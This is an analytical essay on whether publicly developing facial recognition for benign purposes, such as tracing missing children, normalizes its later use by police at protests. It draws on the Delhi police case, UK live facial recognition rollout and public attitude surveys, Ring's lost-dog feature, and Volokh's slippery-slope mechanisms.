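# Whether Openly Developing a Risky AI Capability Legitimizes Its Later Misuse

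## The claim, its terms and its four premises

Public bodies, universities and companies often develop AI systems openly and for purposes that hardly anyone opposes, although the same systems could do serious harm in other hands. Some critics, many of them in privacy law, argue that this is dangerous because people get used to the technology, and fewer of them object when someone later proposes a harmful use. Opponents answer that publicity allows courts, journalists, legislators and rival experts to notice the harmful use and stop it. The debate began over surveillance and now includes what AI researchers and laboratories should publish.

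In a hypothetical case, a city's child-protection agency announces that it will build a face-search system to find missing children. It names its contractor, holds public meetings and reports each year how many children it has traced, and residents welcome the system. Six years later, the city's police use the same system to identify people in photographs of a demonstration. If the police had asked for this use at the first public meeting, residents would have refused. The question is whether the agency's openness made it easier for the police to use the system this way.

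### Three kinds of facial recognition

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called a template, and scores how alike two templates are. When the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the software reports a match. The software's effects also depend on how many comparisons the operator runs and whose faces are compared.

Face verification compares one face with one record to check that a person is who they claim to be. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it. Face identification compares one face with many records to find out whose it is. The child-protection agency needs identification. A social worker photographs a boy in a shelter who cannot give his surname, and the software ranks the pictures in the missing-children file by likeness. Live scanning searches a whole crowd. Cameras pick up every passing face, and the software checks each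 one against a watchlist within moments, though nobody has stopped or agreed to it.

The EU's AI Act draws similar lines in its definitions, which appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Remote identification there means identifying people who take no active part in it, whether or not it happens live. The Commission counts a system as remote if it matches a CCTV still against indexed pictures from the internet, but not if visitors step up to a camera at a stadium gate. The police in the example work from photographs after the event, so they are doing remote identification without live scanning. According to *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*, a summary by the trade body techUK, British police forces run over 25,000 searches a month of CCTV, phone and social-media images against custody photographs, and thirteen forces have scanned crowds live.

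The difference matters because the expected number of false matches grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A phone makes one comparison per attempt, so a stranger will almost never unlock it. The agency, checking one boy against 10,000 missing-child reports, has about a 1% chance of a false match. Police who scan 50,000 marchers against a watchlist of 10,000 make 500 million comparisons and should expect about 500 false matches. Operators can reduce false matches by raising the match threshold, but the software then misses more people who are on the list.

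The engineering, by contrast, hardly changes. The US standards body, NIST (2019), admitted developers to its one-to-many tests only after they had shown high accuracy at one-to-one verification. The agency's system already does one-to-many search. To use it on demonstrators, the police need different records and photographs but no new software.

### The terms

A capability is what a system can do, whoever runs it and for whatever purpose. The agency's system can identify a person from their face. That capability is dual-use, which ordinarily means that it serves both welcome and harmful purposes. Grasso (2026), in *Upstream Dual-Use*, instead emphasizes that institutions with conflicting aims may all use the same system and all count as using it legitimately. The example fits that reading well, since the police would defend what they did.

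Open development means building a capability while its existence, purpose and sponsor are public. It need not include open release. Open release means publishing the methods, code, data or model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) so that others can use or rebuild the capability. The agency developed its system openly and released nothing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made an open release in July 2026, when it put the full weights of its Kimi K3 model online for anyone to download, as *Smile, You're At A Protest*, from the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, recounts. A benign sponsor is the body for which developers first build a capability, when people widely accept both that body and its stated purpose. The agency is also a benign sponsor.

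Misuse is a later use that the people who accepted the first use would have rejected had anyone proposed it at the start. The AI Act instead defines misuse as a departure from the intended purpose, which is whatever the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the agency had printed "and other public safety needs" deep in its manual, police use would have passed the legal test, yet residents would have been just as appalled. The definition based on residents' judgment has a drawback too, because it counts a new use as misuse even when people have good reasons to change their minds. If residents would have refused at the start to let the agency look for lost dementia patients, but had sound reasons to agree six years later, the search would still count as misuse.

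### Two senses of legitimation

Legitimation is the process by which the public, officials, courts or professionals come to accept a use as proper. Whether they are right to accept it is a separate question, but the word "legitimize" can refer to either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive concept of legitimacy, about what people believe, from a normative one, about what is justified. The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic descriptive account, in which a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it, based on tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in legality. On the normative account, people may obey a state that has no right to their obedience.

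The claim about open development needs only the descriptive sense of "legitimize." It predicts that fewer people will object to the police search, or that they will object less forcefully, and this could be true even if the search is plainly wrong. The claim can therefore hold even though a child-protection agency's good intentions cannot excuse the police. Nearly everyone agrees that they cannot, including the critics, who worry because they think the search would still be unjustified.

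The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that a power relationship is not legitimate merely because the people under it believe it is. It is legitimate, he held, "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs". In the example, the police can appeal to residents' reasons for approving face search when they search for demonstrators if residents approved because they trust the city to use technology for public safety, but not if they approved because it brings lost children home. Whether their approval extends to a later use depends on what they thought they were accepting, which a public campaign for the first use helps determine.

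### The argument

Critics rarely set the argument out in steps. Put in order, it has four premises.

1. Open development for a benign purpose makes a capability familiar and accepted.
2. That acceptance carries over to other uses of the capability.
3. Public or official resistance is a real barrier to misuse.
4. Resistance would have been stronger without open development.

Therefore open development makes misuse more likely.

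The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog comes closest to asserting the first two premises outright. In the abstract of *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog holds that "seemingly benign and positive uses" can set off normalization, which is legitimation through familiarity, where people object less to something because they have become used to it. *Privacy Nicks*, by Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), explains the mechanism. Doorbell cameras, smart glasses and fitness watches each intrude too little to be regulated, and people get used to the intrusions and resign themselves to them. American privacy law bases its limits on what people expect, so as expectations fall, the limits do too, and the next intrusion looks smaller than it would have before. The three openly defend this as a slippery slope, an argument that an acceptable first step makes an unacceptable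 later one more likely.

Their argument is about exposure to surveillance products in daily use, though, and would apply equally to a doorbell camera that a firm had designed in secret. It supports the first two premises but has no bearing on the fourth, which compares open development with an alternative.

Sociological work on why approval of one thing carries over to another is useful for the second premise. *Legitimacy as a Social Process* (Johnson, Dowd and Ridgeway, 2006) describes four stages by which something new becomes part of the accepted order: innovation, local validation, diffusion and general validation. Diffusion in that paper is the spread of an accepted practice, but in the rest of this discussion it is only the spread of the means to do something. In the example, the agency builds the system, the city approves it, other cities copy it, and face search finally becomes one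 of the things that cities simply do, with nobody asking any longer what the first city approved it for.

That sequence does not guarantee that the approval will extend to the police. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and the Diffusion of Legitimacy* (Rossman, 2014) models people as adopting an innovation without looking at what others do if it fits a category they already accept, and copying their neighbours if it does not. On this model, the police benefit if residents think of the system as "public safety technology" but gain little if they think of it as "child protection". *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, 2026) distinguishes authorization cues from endorsement cues, roughly the approval of those in authority and the approval of peers, and studies how each shapes a person's own view of an organization. A benign sponsor receives both kinds of cue, but they are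 about the sponsor and not the police, who are a separate organization.

Grasso offers the version closest to AI development. Grasso hypothesizes, but does not test, that the trust people place in a model during design, training and validation affects which later uses seem reasonable, so that the same model passes from an administrative office to an enforcement office without fresh scrutiny. Grasso says this happens "under conditions of opacity", where outsiders cannot see the training data or the validation criteria. If that is right, more openness during development might make trust less likely to carry over to later uses.

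### A real case close to the example

Something very like the invented story happened in Delhi. In early 2018 the Delhi High Court told the city's police to run a two-week trial of a private company's facial recognition software to trace missing children, after the central government said its own software was not ready, Deccan Herald reported. Police ran the faces of about 45,000 children through the system and matched 2,930 of them to missing-child records in four days, according to *Technology helps police identify 3,000 missing children in four days* (Hudson, 2018). On 22 December 2019 police used the software to screen the crowd at a rally held by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. *Privacy fears as Indian police use facial recognition at Modi rally* (Chandran, 2019) called this a first for India. Police had also begun using the software on footage of protests against a new citizenship law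 to pick out "habitual protesters", according to an Indian newspaper's unnamed sources cited in The Star's *Police use face recognition software as India protests intensify* (2019).

The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, used India's right-to-information law to ask the Delhi Police how they were using facial recognition and on what authority. According to the group's Project Panoptic page *Delhi Police*, the police replied in February 2020 that they were using the technology to match faces in investigations, and named the missing-children judgment as their legal basis. The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology* lists further uses after the riots of 2020, the Red Fort violence of 2021 and more riots in 2022. Critics call this function creep, the gradual extension of a system beyond its original purpose. Koops's *The Concept of Function Creep* defines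 it as a transformative change that passes almost unnoticed.

This is about as direct as evidence for the second premise gets. Acceptance of the first use carried over when police cited a court order to justify something the court had not ordered. But it was officials who had accepted the first use. The Foundation sent the police a legal notice in December 2019 asking them to stop, and protesters and lawyers were still objecting in 2026, so the case gives the first premise little support if that premise is about the public.

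The Delhi case is awkward for the third premise too, because the police carried on despite the notice. It also gives almost no support to the fourth. Carnegie Endowment (2020) noted that when the Foundation asked the home ministry about the legality of a national facial recognition system, the ministry pointed to a 2009 Cabinet note, which Carnegie said is not law. Officials who could rely on such an old note probably did not need missing children as a justification. Delhi also differs from the invented city in that its police publicly adopted a private company's product instead of developing their own.

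### Acceptance, means and control

Open development could affect later misuse by three routes, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another. It helps to write the probability of misuse as a product:

P(misuse) = P(someone attempts it) × P(they have the means) × P(nobody stops them)

with each factor conditional on the ones before it. Legitimation acts on the last factor, and perhaps on the first. In the example the police, the software and the photographs are all the same as they would have been without it, and the difference is that the newspaper runs the story on an inside page and the police chief expected as much before asking.

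Diffusion affects the middle factor. If the agency had published its code and weights, police in other cities could have run the search, and so could a stalker, who needs nobody's approval. Keeping the weights private would stop the stalker but do nothing about the newspaper. In the example, the agency released nothing, and the city's police could run the search because the system already existed nearby. They could have done so even if the agency had built the system quietly.

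Governability is the ability of outsiders to see a use, object to it and end it. It acts on the last factor in the opposite direction from legitimation. Because the agency was open, residents know that the system exists, who built it and what the agency promised. A council can write a purpose limit, a rule confining the system to stated uses, and a court can hold the police to it. Openness has already been of some use to objectors in Delhi, who could not have cited the police's stated purpose if it had not been public. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports that India's Supreme Court agreed in August 2026 to hear a challenge by a member of parliament, A. A. Rahim, to facial recognition at a student protest. His petition relies partly on the police's earlier position that the tool was for tracing missing persons and identifying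 the dead.

So the fourth premise has to be a claim about a net effect. Openness may soften people's objections while also giving them better means to object, and the premise holds only if the first effect is larger. The premise must also specify what would have happened if the agency had not developed the system openly. It looks strong if the alternative was no face search anywhere in the city, but weak if the alternative was the same system built in secret, because residents don't resist a system they have never heard of.

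### Whose resistance

The third premise concerns public or official resistance, which covers groups that behave differently. Residents can march, vote and complain, but their consent usually has conditions. In the foreword to *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, the minister saw signs that the British public supported police use of the technology, provided that it came with the necessary safeguards. The worry in the second premise is that this support will continue after the safeguards are gone.

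Judges matter most where their test depends on public attitudes. Hartzog and colleagues argue that American courts become more permissive as people get used to intrusions, because judges ask what privacy people reasonably expect. In India, since the Supreme Court's Puttaswamy judgment, an intrusion on privacy has needed a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionality, none of which depends on what people are used to. In the Delhi High Court, the government still appealed to habit when it defended the filming of the 2026 protesters, saying that "every protest is videographed", according to Thapliyal (2026), in *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'*. That argument defended the use of cameras, and BOOM objected that a face match, unlike a video, produces a name, an address and a file.

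In the Supreme Court, the police made a narrower claim. They said they had looked only for people with criminal records, 2,873 of whom the system identified in a week, Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. BOOM replied that finding those people meant scanning everybody else. This is again the difference between identification and live scanning, and a court that misses it could approve live scanning while believing it is approving identification.

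Officials inside the system can block misuse most directly. The director of the invented agency could refuse to give the police a login. The Delhi police had no such outsider to ask. They were governed by their own executive order of June 2022, which BOOM says allowed face recognition for missing children, unclaimed bodies and serious crime, and did not mention protests. Engineers can also refuse, but the police need no further engineering once the agency's system works. A contractor's staff who would never have built a tool for finding demonstrators may therefore learn that they have built one only when the names come out.

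## Whether familiarity wears down opposition

If the first premise is right, people should object less to a capability as they get used to it. England and Wales are a good place to check, because police there have used facial recognition on crowds in public for about ten years and pollsters have asked about it since 2019. But because the police bought their software instead of developing it (the Japanese company NEC supplied the early systems), the case can show only whether seeing a technology in use makes people accept it, not whether watching someone build it does.

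### The rollout since 2016

London's Metropolitan Police tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016. South Wales Police followed in 2017, and The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition technology use* dates police use in Britain from that year. The camera was usually on a van, and an officer checked any watchlist match before deciding whether to stop the person.

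Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, came across one of these vans while Christmas shopping in December 2017 and another while protesting outside an arms fair in March 2018. He sued with the help of the civil liberties group Liberty, lost in 2019, and won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The judges held that the rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to send the vans. They also faulted the force's data-protection assessment and said the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

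However, the appeal judges saw no error in the lower court's view that the two scans were a proportionate interference with Bridges's privacy, the point that matters most to critics. Police could carry on scanning once they had better rules, and the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance in 2022.

The large expansion came after the riots of summer 2024, when the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider use of facial recognition. A year later the home secretary announced ten vans for seven forces, and in January 2026 the Home Office said it would pay for forty more, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026). Fifty vans would be enough to give one to each of the 43 forces in England and Wales. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026) reports that about 18 of those forces were using live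 facial recognition in some form by July 2026. Statewatch cites a Guardian count of 2.2 million faces scanned by Essex police in 2024 and 2025, which led to 117 arrests, or roughly one for every 19,000 scans.

Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Metropolitan Police also tried fixed cameras on lampposts in the town centre of Croydon, in south London. They monitored the cameras remotely, with officers waiting in the street to make stops. The force reported scanning almost half a million faces, with one false alert. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government credited the pilot with 173 arrests and pointed to a 10.5% fall in crime in the area against the previous year. Without a similar town centre for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused. When Statewatch asked for information about the project,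 the force replied that it would include the information in its annual report around October 2026.

In mid-May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition in policing the "Unite the Kingdom" march, organized by the far-right activist Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, known as Tommy Robinson. A senior officer told reporters that it was the first time the force had used the cameras in a protest policing operation. Statewatch calls it the first use at any protest, but police had used a facial recognition van at a protest outside the Cardiff arms fair eight years earlier.

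Other uses have spread with less publicity. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) revealed in August that Preston and North Tyneside councils were each running more than 100 facial recognition cameras. In November Big Brother Watch (2026), a privacy campaign group, objected to 100 London officers trialling handheld devices that scan faces in the street.

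Immigration officers have also tested live facial recognition. In November 2025, two pilots at the ferry port of Holyhead scanned 7,500 faces and led to one arrest, according to Biometric Update's *UK live facial recognition trial on again at Holyhead*. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document*, issued in February 2026, set out how officers should use the technology openly to find people "of immigration law enforcement interest". By November the Home Office was considering it for transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). Harkness (2026) noted in *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* that the department's documents on the plan had disappeared from its website a day after the press wrote about them.

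### A law that has not yet reached Parliament

Police have done all this under common-law powers, data-protection law and their own guidance. In the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out its planned legislation, the government promised a framework "making it clear when use of these technologies can be justified". In July Lord Foster, who chairs the House of Lords justice committee, asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why she had let forces move from vans to fixed cameras before that framework existed. She answered that existing law provided a basis, and that a new framework would make forces apply it consistently.

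The government published its plans on 4 November. Police would be able to scan only where officers believe wanted people could be present, and any system they use would have to pass independent tests for bias. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the scheme to "other public bodies".

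The bill had still not reached Parliament on 17 November. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Eight days later, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, according to the committee's *New inquiry* (2026).

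Ministers decided to expand police use of the technology before they had finished consulting the public, which fits poorly with the idea that officials wait for people to get used to something. The Home Office opened its consultation on 4 December 2025, saying that it wanted police to use the technology on a "significantly greater scale". It announced the forty extra vans on 26 January, before the consultation closed on 12 February, and Big Brother Watch called the timing "especially egregious".

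### Why the surveys do not make a trend

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, surveyed British adults in 2019 for *Beyond Face Value*. It ran broader surveys of attitudes to AI in 2022/23 and late 2024 with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The government then commissioned its own survey, which the Home Office published as *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025).

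| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 2019 | 4,109 adults | Support for police use in criminal investigations | About 70% in support |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes | Late 2024 | 3,513 adults | Whether police use is beneficial and, separately, whether it is a concern | 91% saw a benefit, 39% were concerned |
| Home Office | 6–24 January 2025 | 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales | Whether they "support or oppose the use of facial recognition technology in policing" | 64% in support, 11% opposed |

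The main figures come from different questions, so they don't show that approval rose from 70% to 91% in five years and then fell to 64% within a few months. Nothing happened that winter to explain such a fall. The 2019 question named a purpose that most people like. People could answer yes to the question about benefit while disliking the technology, and many did. Since 91% saw a benefit and 39% were concerned, at least 30% must have been in both groups. The Home Office asked about policing in general and allowed people to take neither side, which about a quarter of them did.

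The two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute are the best pair to compare, because the later one repeated much of the earlier one. But both took place before most of the vans arrived, as did a King's College London survey of June 2025. A change between 2022/23 and late 2024 would be some evidence of how public mood shifted during the years of occasional trials, but very little evidence of how regular scanning affects it.

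The way officials present survey answers can make them harder to interpret. When the Home Office launched its consultation, it told the press that 88% of people thought it at least sometimes acceptable for police to look for suspects with live facial recognition. That total combines 24% who said "always", 35% who said "usually" and 29% who said only "sometimes". People in the last group might accept the cameras only in a murder hunt.

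Even firm answers depended on the question. Of the 306 respondents who said police should never use live scanning to find suspects, 54% accepted it for murder when the online questionnaire listed particular offences, and only 30% still ruled it out for every offence. Their opposition was already weaker than their first answer suggested, before they had time to get used to the technology.

Repeating the Home Office survey would be a much better test than any of these comparisons. Pollsters need about 1,500 respondents in each round to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in opposition from 11% to 8% at the 5% significance level. The Home Office's sample had an effective size of about 2,700 after weighting, so it could detect such a fall by asking a new sample the same questions now that the vans are in use. Asking the same people again, in Croydon and in a similar town without cameras,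 would be better still, because it would separate the effect of the cameras from that of the news.

### Few people had seen the cameras

Familiarity can't explain much of the support in January 2025, because few respondents were familiar with police use. Only 25% had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about it, and 11% had never heard of it. 422 respondents had seen or heard anything about police using it in their own area, and 29% of those, about 120 people or 3% of the sample, mentioned police vans as a source.

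Support for live scanning at protests also came early. Sixteen months before the Metropolitan Police tried it at one, 64% of respondents picked protests and public demonstrations from a list of places where it would be acceptable. It had hardly been used that way by then, so familiarity is very unlikely to explain their support.

The breakdown by group is stronger evidence against the premise. Men, Black respondents, graduates and lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents were all more likely than others both to have heard a good deal about police use and to oppose it. The exception was people aged 55 and over, who knew more and approved more. Because the comparison is between groups, it cannot show that learning about the technology turned anyone against it. Black Londoners, for example, may follow the subject closely because they already distrust the police. Still, if familiarity reliably softened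 opposition, we would expect less opposition in the best-informed groups.

Trust makes a much bigger difference. Among respondents who trusted the police completely, 81% supported facial recognition, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all. This fits the critics' point that people accept a technology when they like its sponsor, though here the trust came before the cameras and did not result from them.

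Acceptance of the different techniques partly supports the premise. Searching CCTV stills against police photographs was the best known, and 97% found it at least sometimes acceptable. Handheld scanning was the least known and the least accepted, at 84%. But more people accepted live scanning to find vulnerable people (91%) than to find suspects (88%), although far fewer had heard of its use for vulnerable people, so purpose counted for more than familiarity in that case. Despite the lower support for handheld scanners, London's police were giving them to 100 officers in 2026.

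### What exposure does to people

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, has found that people who use biometric technology more in everyday life are more comfortable with it. This is the best British evidence that familiarity wears down opposition, but comfort also encourages use, since people who are comfortable with face unlock are the ones who switch it on. Phone owners also choose to be scanned, unlike the people scanned by a police van.

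In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, invented Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times each. They rated the ones they had seen more often more favourably, even though they had learned nothing more about them. Philip Brickman and colleagues (1972), in *Drive and Predisposition as Factors in the Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, found that the effect could reverse when people disliked the thing at the start. If that carries over to technology, a benign first use matters because it sets the first impression. People who first encounter face search through a story about lost children would like it more with repetition, while people who first encounter it through a wrongful arrest would not. This inference is weak, because a nonsense word, unlike face search, has no power over the person reading it.

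In a Finnish experiment described in *Long-Term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012), Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues fitted ten volunteer households with cameras and microphones, recorded their computer, phone and television use, and followed them for six months. Residents gradually got used to the surveillance, even those who disliked it. They mainly changed how they lived with the equipment, and several kept finding ways to hide from it. The sample was small and unusually willing, but this is one of the few studies of how people adapt to surveillance over months. It supports the premise that people carry on as normal while still objecting, which is weaker than the critics' claim that familiarity wears down opposition.

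Comparisons between countries also weakly suggest that familiarity reduces opposition. For *Between Security and Convenience*, Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel (2021) surveyed 6,633 people online and found that 67% accepted facial recognition in China, against 50% in the UK, 48% in the US and 38% in Germany. Chinese respondents had encountered the technology most often, but their government also limits criticism, and Germany has a history of the state keeping files on its citizens. These differences could also help explain the results.

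### An advertisement about lost dogs

Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, caused alarm by advertising a harmless and appealing use of its cameras. Its advertisement during the Super Bowl in February 2026, seen by tens of millions of people, promoted Search Party, a feature that helps people find lost dogs. An owner posts a picture of the dog, software looks for a similar animal in footage from neighbours' outdoor cameras, and a neighbour whose camera may have recorded it can choose to share the clip.

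Many viewers saw a company search a whole neighbourhood's cameras at once for a lost dog, and asked what would stop it from searching for a person. Ring had recently added a feature that recognizes people's faces, as critics such as Senator Ed Markey quickly pointed out. Within days, Ring and Flock Safety, which sells number-plate readers to American police, cancelled a planned link that would have let police using Flock's software ask Ring owners for footage. The companies said the work would have taken more time and money than they had expected, but given the timing, the outcry probably contributed. Ring kept the dog-search feature, Search Party.

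Critics such as Hartzog and colleagues often cite doorbell cameras as an example of quiet normalization. Ring had been selling the cameras for over a decade, and millions of Americans were used to them, but hardly any had thought about the network behind them until a 30-second advertisement showed what it could do. People can evidently be familiar with a product without being familiar with everything it makes possible, and a cheerful public demonstration can alert them to the rest.

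The case is limited evidence against the premise. The protest stopped a business arrangement before it began, but the dog search kept running, and Ring's customers may well have stopped thinking about the dog search a year from now.

### Habituation, informed approval and resignation

Suppose the Home Office repeated its survey in 2027 and again found 64% in support and 11% opposed. Critics would say people had got used to the cameras, and ministers would say people had seen the results and approved, but both explanations could be wrong.

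Habituation means people stop minding something because they stop noticing it. If people were getting used to the cameras this way, their worries should fade as the cameras spread, whether or not the technology had improved, and fade fastest where the cameras are. This kind of approval would be easy to extend to other uses, because it never depended on how the police used the system.

People whose approval is informed would know more than before and have reasons for their view. Their support would change with the facts, dropping after a run of wrongful stops or a leak of the watchlist. In the Home Office survey, support did vary with the circumstances. Live scanning was acceptable to 81% of respondents at airports and 37% on residential streets, and 79% found it always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, against 36% in low-crime ones. These judgments look reasoned, but respondents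 had little information. The questionnaire's description of live scanning mentioned that an officer reviews each match, but not that watchlists might include children. Liberty later reported, in its guide to the consultation, that hundreds of children, some as young as 12, were on police watchlists.

A resigned person still objects but sees no point in acting on it. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper measured this among American internet users in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015). They asked people whether they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them, and whether they had come to accept that they had little. Of those surveyed, 58% agreed with both statements. If asked only whether they accept online tracking, they could easily have seemed content.

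The Home Office's published findings include no such pair of questions, but some of the answers would fit resignation. Most respondents (68%) worried that someone would misuse or hack the system, 46% worried about their lack of control over what data police collect, and only 23% said it made them feel safer. Support was mild, with 49% tending to support and 14% strongly in favour. Two-thirds (67%) said that live scanning would not affect whether they entered an area. That could be because they don't mind it, think it worthwhile, or have to pass the van to reach the station.

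The distinction between resignation and habituation matters because resigned people can still resist. They will object again if they get a real choice or a reason to think that complaining will work, which may be part of what happened to Ring. Habituated people have no objection left to revive. Resignation also isn't legitimation, since a person who thinks a search is improper but puts up with it has not accepted it as proper. Hartzog and colleagues don't separate resignation from habituation when they write of people getting used to intrusions and resigning themselves to them, and nobody can yet tell from the British figures how much there is of either.

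The clearest sign of resignation in Britain comes from the technology's organized opponents, who know more about it than almost anyone. Liberty called for a ban when Bridges won in 2020. Its guide to the consultation still called wanting the cameras gone "a legitimate view", but said that since ministers and police were committed to them, Liberty would try "to get what safeguards we can in place". It held out for a complete ban only at protests. In June 2026 digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of protections they called the minimum necessary, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports. Statewatch still told the government to prohibit most uses. These groups still disliked the cameras, but they changed their demands because they had concluded that the vans were staying.

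## How accepting one use can lead to accepting the next

Liberty's retreat from a ban to safeguards shows how people can end up living with a use they never approved. The second premise makes a stronger claim, that people who accept one use of a capability become readier to accept others. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh tried to work out how this could happen. He defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision A, which someone might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will choose B, which that person opposes. A can lead to B even when the two are easy to tell apart, if the voters, officials and judges who later decide about B don't care about the difference.

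Volokh found several ways that accepting one thing can lead to accepting another. Some involve a change in people's attitudes, as the critics of open development expect, but others can happen even when attitudes stay the same.

### A vote in which nobody's view of surveillance changes

Volokh imagines a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps. Voters can have no cameras (0), cameras with no face recognition and tapes that the police soon reuse (A), or cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive (B). If cost didn't matter, 20% would want no cameras, 20% would want A but not B, and 60% would want B. But 30% of the people who like cameras think they cost too much, which splits the voters as follows.

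| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0 | A | B | Oppose cameras on principle (20%), or like limited cameras but not the price (6%) |
| 18% | 0 | B | A | Cameras cost too much, but if the money is spent, the police should get full use of them |
| 14% | A | 0 | B | Want limited cameras and nothing more |
| 42% | B | A | 0 | Want as much surveillance as possible, whatever it costs |

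Volokh assumes that any change needs 55% of the vote, because checks such as second chambers and vetoes make laws harder to pass. If someone proposes B at the start, only the 42% who want as much camera use as they can get prefer it to having no cameras, so it fails. If someone proposes A instead, the 14% who want limited cameras join the 42%, and A passes with 56%. A few years later, someone proposes B again. The 18% who thought cameras were a waste of money now prefer B to A, because they would rather use the cameras fully than partly, and B passes with 60%. By supporting A, the 14% who wanted only limited cameras have helped bring about the result they like least.

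Volokh explains in a footnote why voters would not repeal B, even though 58% of them prefer no cameras to B in the table. The 18% preferred no cameras only because of the price. Once the money has been spent, taking the cameras down saves nothing, so they would vote to keep them, even though their views on surveillance haven't changed.

With the same underlying views, the slide from A to B happens only if between about 8% and 31% of camera supporters balk at the price. If fewer balk, B wins at the first vote, and if more do, A fails too. At least 55% of voters must also like B in principle, so that price is their only possible objection.

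In the missing-children city, residents would have refused the police search on principle, whatever it cost, so what happens in Volokh's vote could not happen among them. It could happen inside the police department, where residents don't vote. Suppose a police chief would like to identify demonstrators but could never get the budget for a face-search system. The chief then finds that the child-protection agency has already paid for one.

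These savings make misuse more likely without making anyone approve of it, so they support the critics' conclusion but not their second premise. They don't support the fourth premise either, since a system the city had built in secret would save the police just as much money.

### When the first use disappoints

People may also accept B because A works badly. In 2001 Volokh published an article defending cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights, under a scheme in which the car's owner could escape the fine by showing that someone else was driving. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide their faces with floppy hats and large sunglasses. The authorities would then want to fine the owner whoever was driving, and voters who had thought that unfair might agree, because drivers getting away with it would annoy them more. Volokh didn't mind fining owners, but he admitted that he hadn't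 foreseen this pressure.

His numerical example is a vote on banning marijuana. A strict ban proposed at the start gets 50% of the vote and fails. A lightly enforced ban gets 60% and passes. A strict ban then also gets 60%, because a fifth of the voters dislike the ban but would rather see it enforced than ignored.

Something similar could happen to the child-protection agency. Suppose it traces only a dozen children in its first year, because it can search only for children whom a social worker has photographed. An official suggests connecting the cameras at the railway station. Some residents who voted against the system might agree, because the city has already bought it, it hardly works, and the children are still missing. The agency's openness would be partly responsible for their support, because it published the disappointing number. But residents could also take that number as a reason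 to close the system, a risk that a secret agency would have avoided.

### Inferring that what is legal is right

The critics mostly have in mind what Volokh calls an attitude-altering slope, where the first decision changes what people think. In his account, most people have no time to study an issue such as police searches, so they reasonably treat the law as evidence. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may reason that Congress probably asked experts before banning it, so it is probably dangerous. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. He cites a survey by Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza in which support for race preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when the interviewer told people that Congress had enacted them.

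His main example is surveillance. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, almost everyone on both sides assumed the phone ruling was right and argued only about whether the internet was similar.

Volokh expects such slippery slopes where many people have no strong opinion, voters are pragmatic rather than ideological and trust the legal system, and the subject looks complicated. He calls these conjectures plausible but unproven. Facial recognition seems to meet at least the conditions about opinion and complexity. About a quarter of respondents in the Home Office survey took neither side on police use, and hardly anyone can judge a match threshold.

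People draw different conclusions from a law depending on the reason they think lies behind it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of this part of the article, Volokh returns to the red-light cameras. Some people will conclude that the government may photograph drivers who are breaking the law. Others will conclude that it may record whatever happens in public, which would justify cameras on every street. As the original debate fades, people remember the law but forget its limits. The judges in *Smith* gave three reasons, including that phone users knew the company recorded the numbers they dialled. That reason did not fit the internet well, and by 2001 hardly anyone mentioned it.

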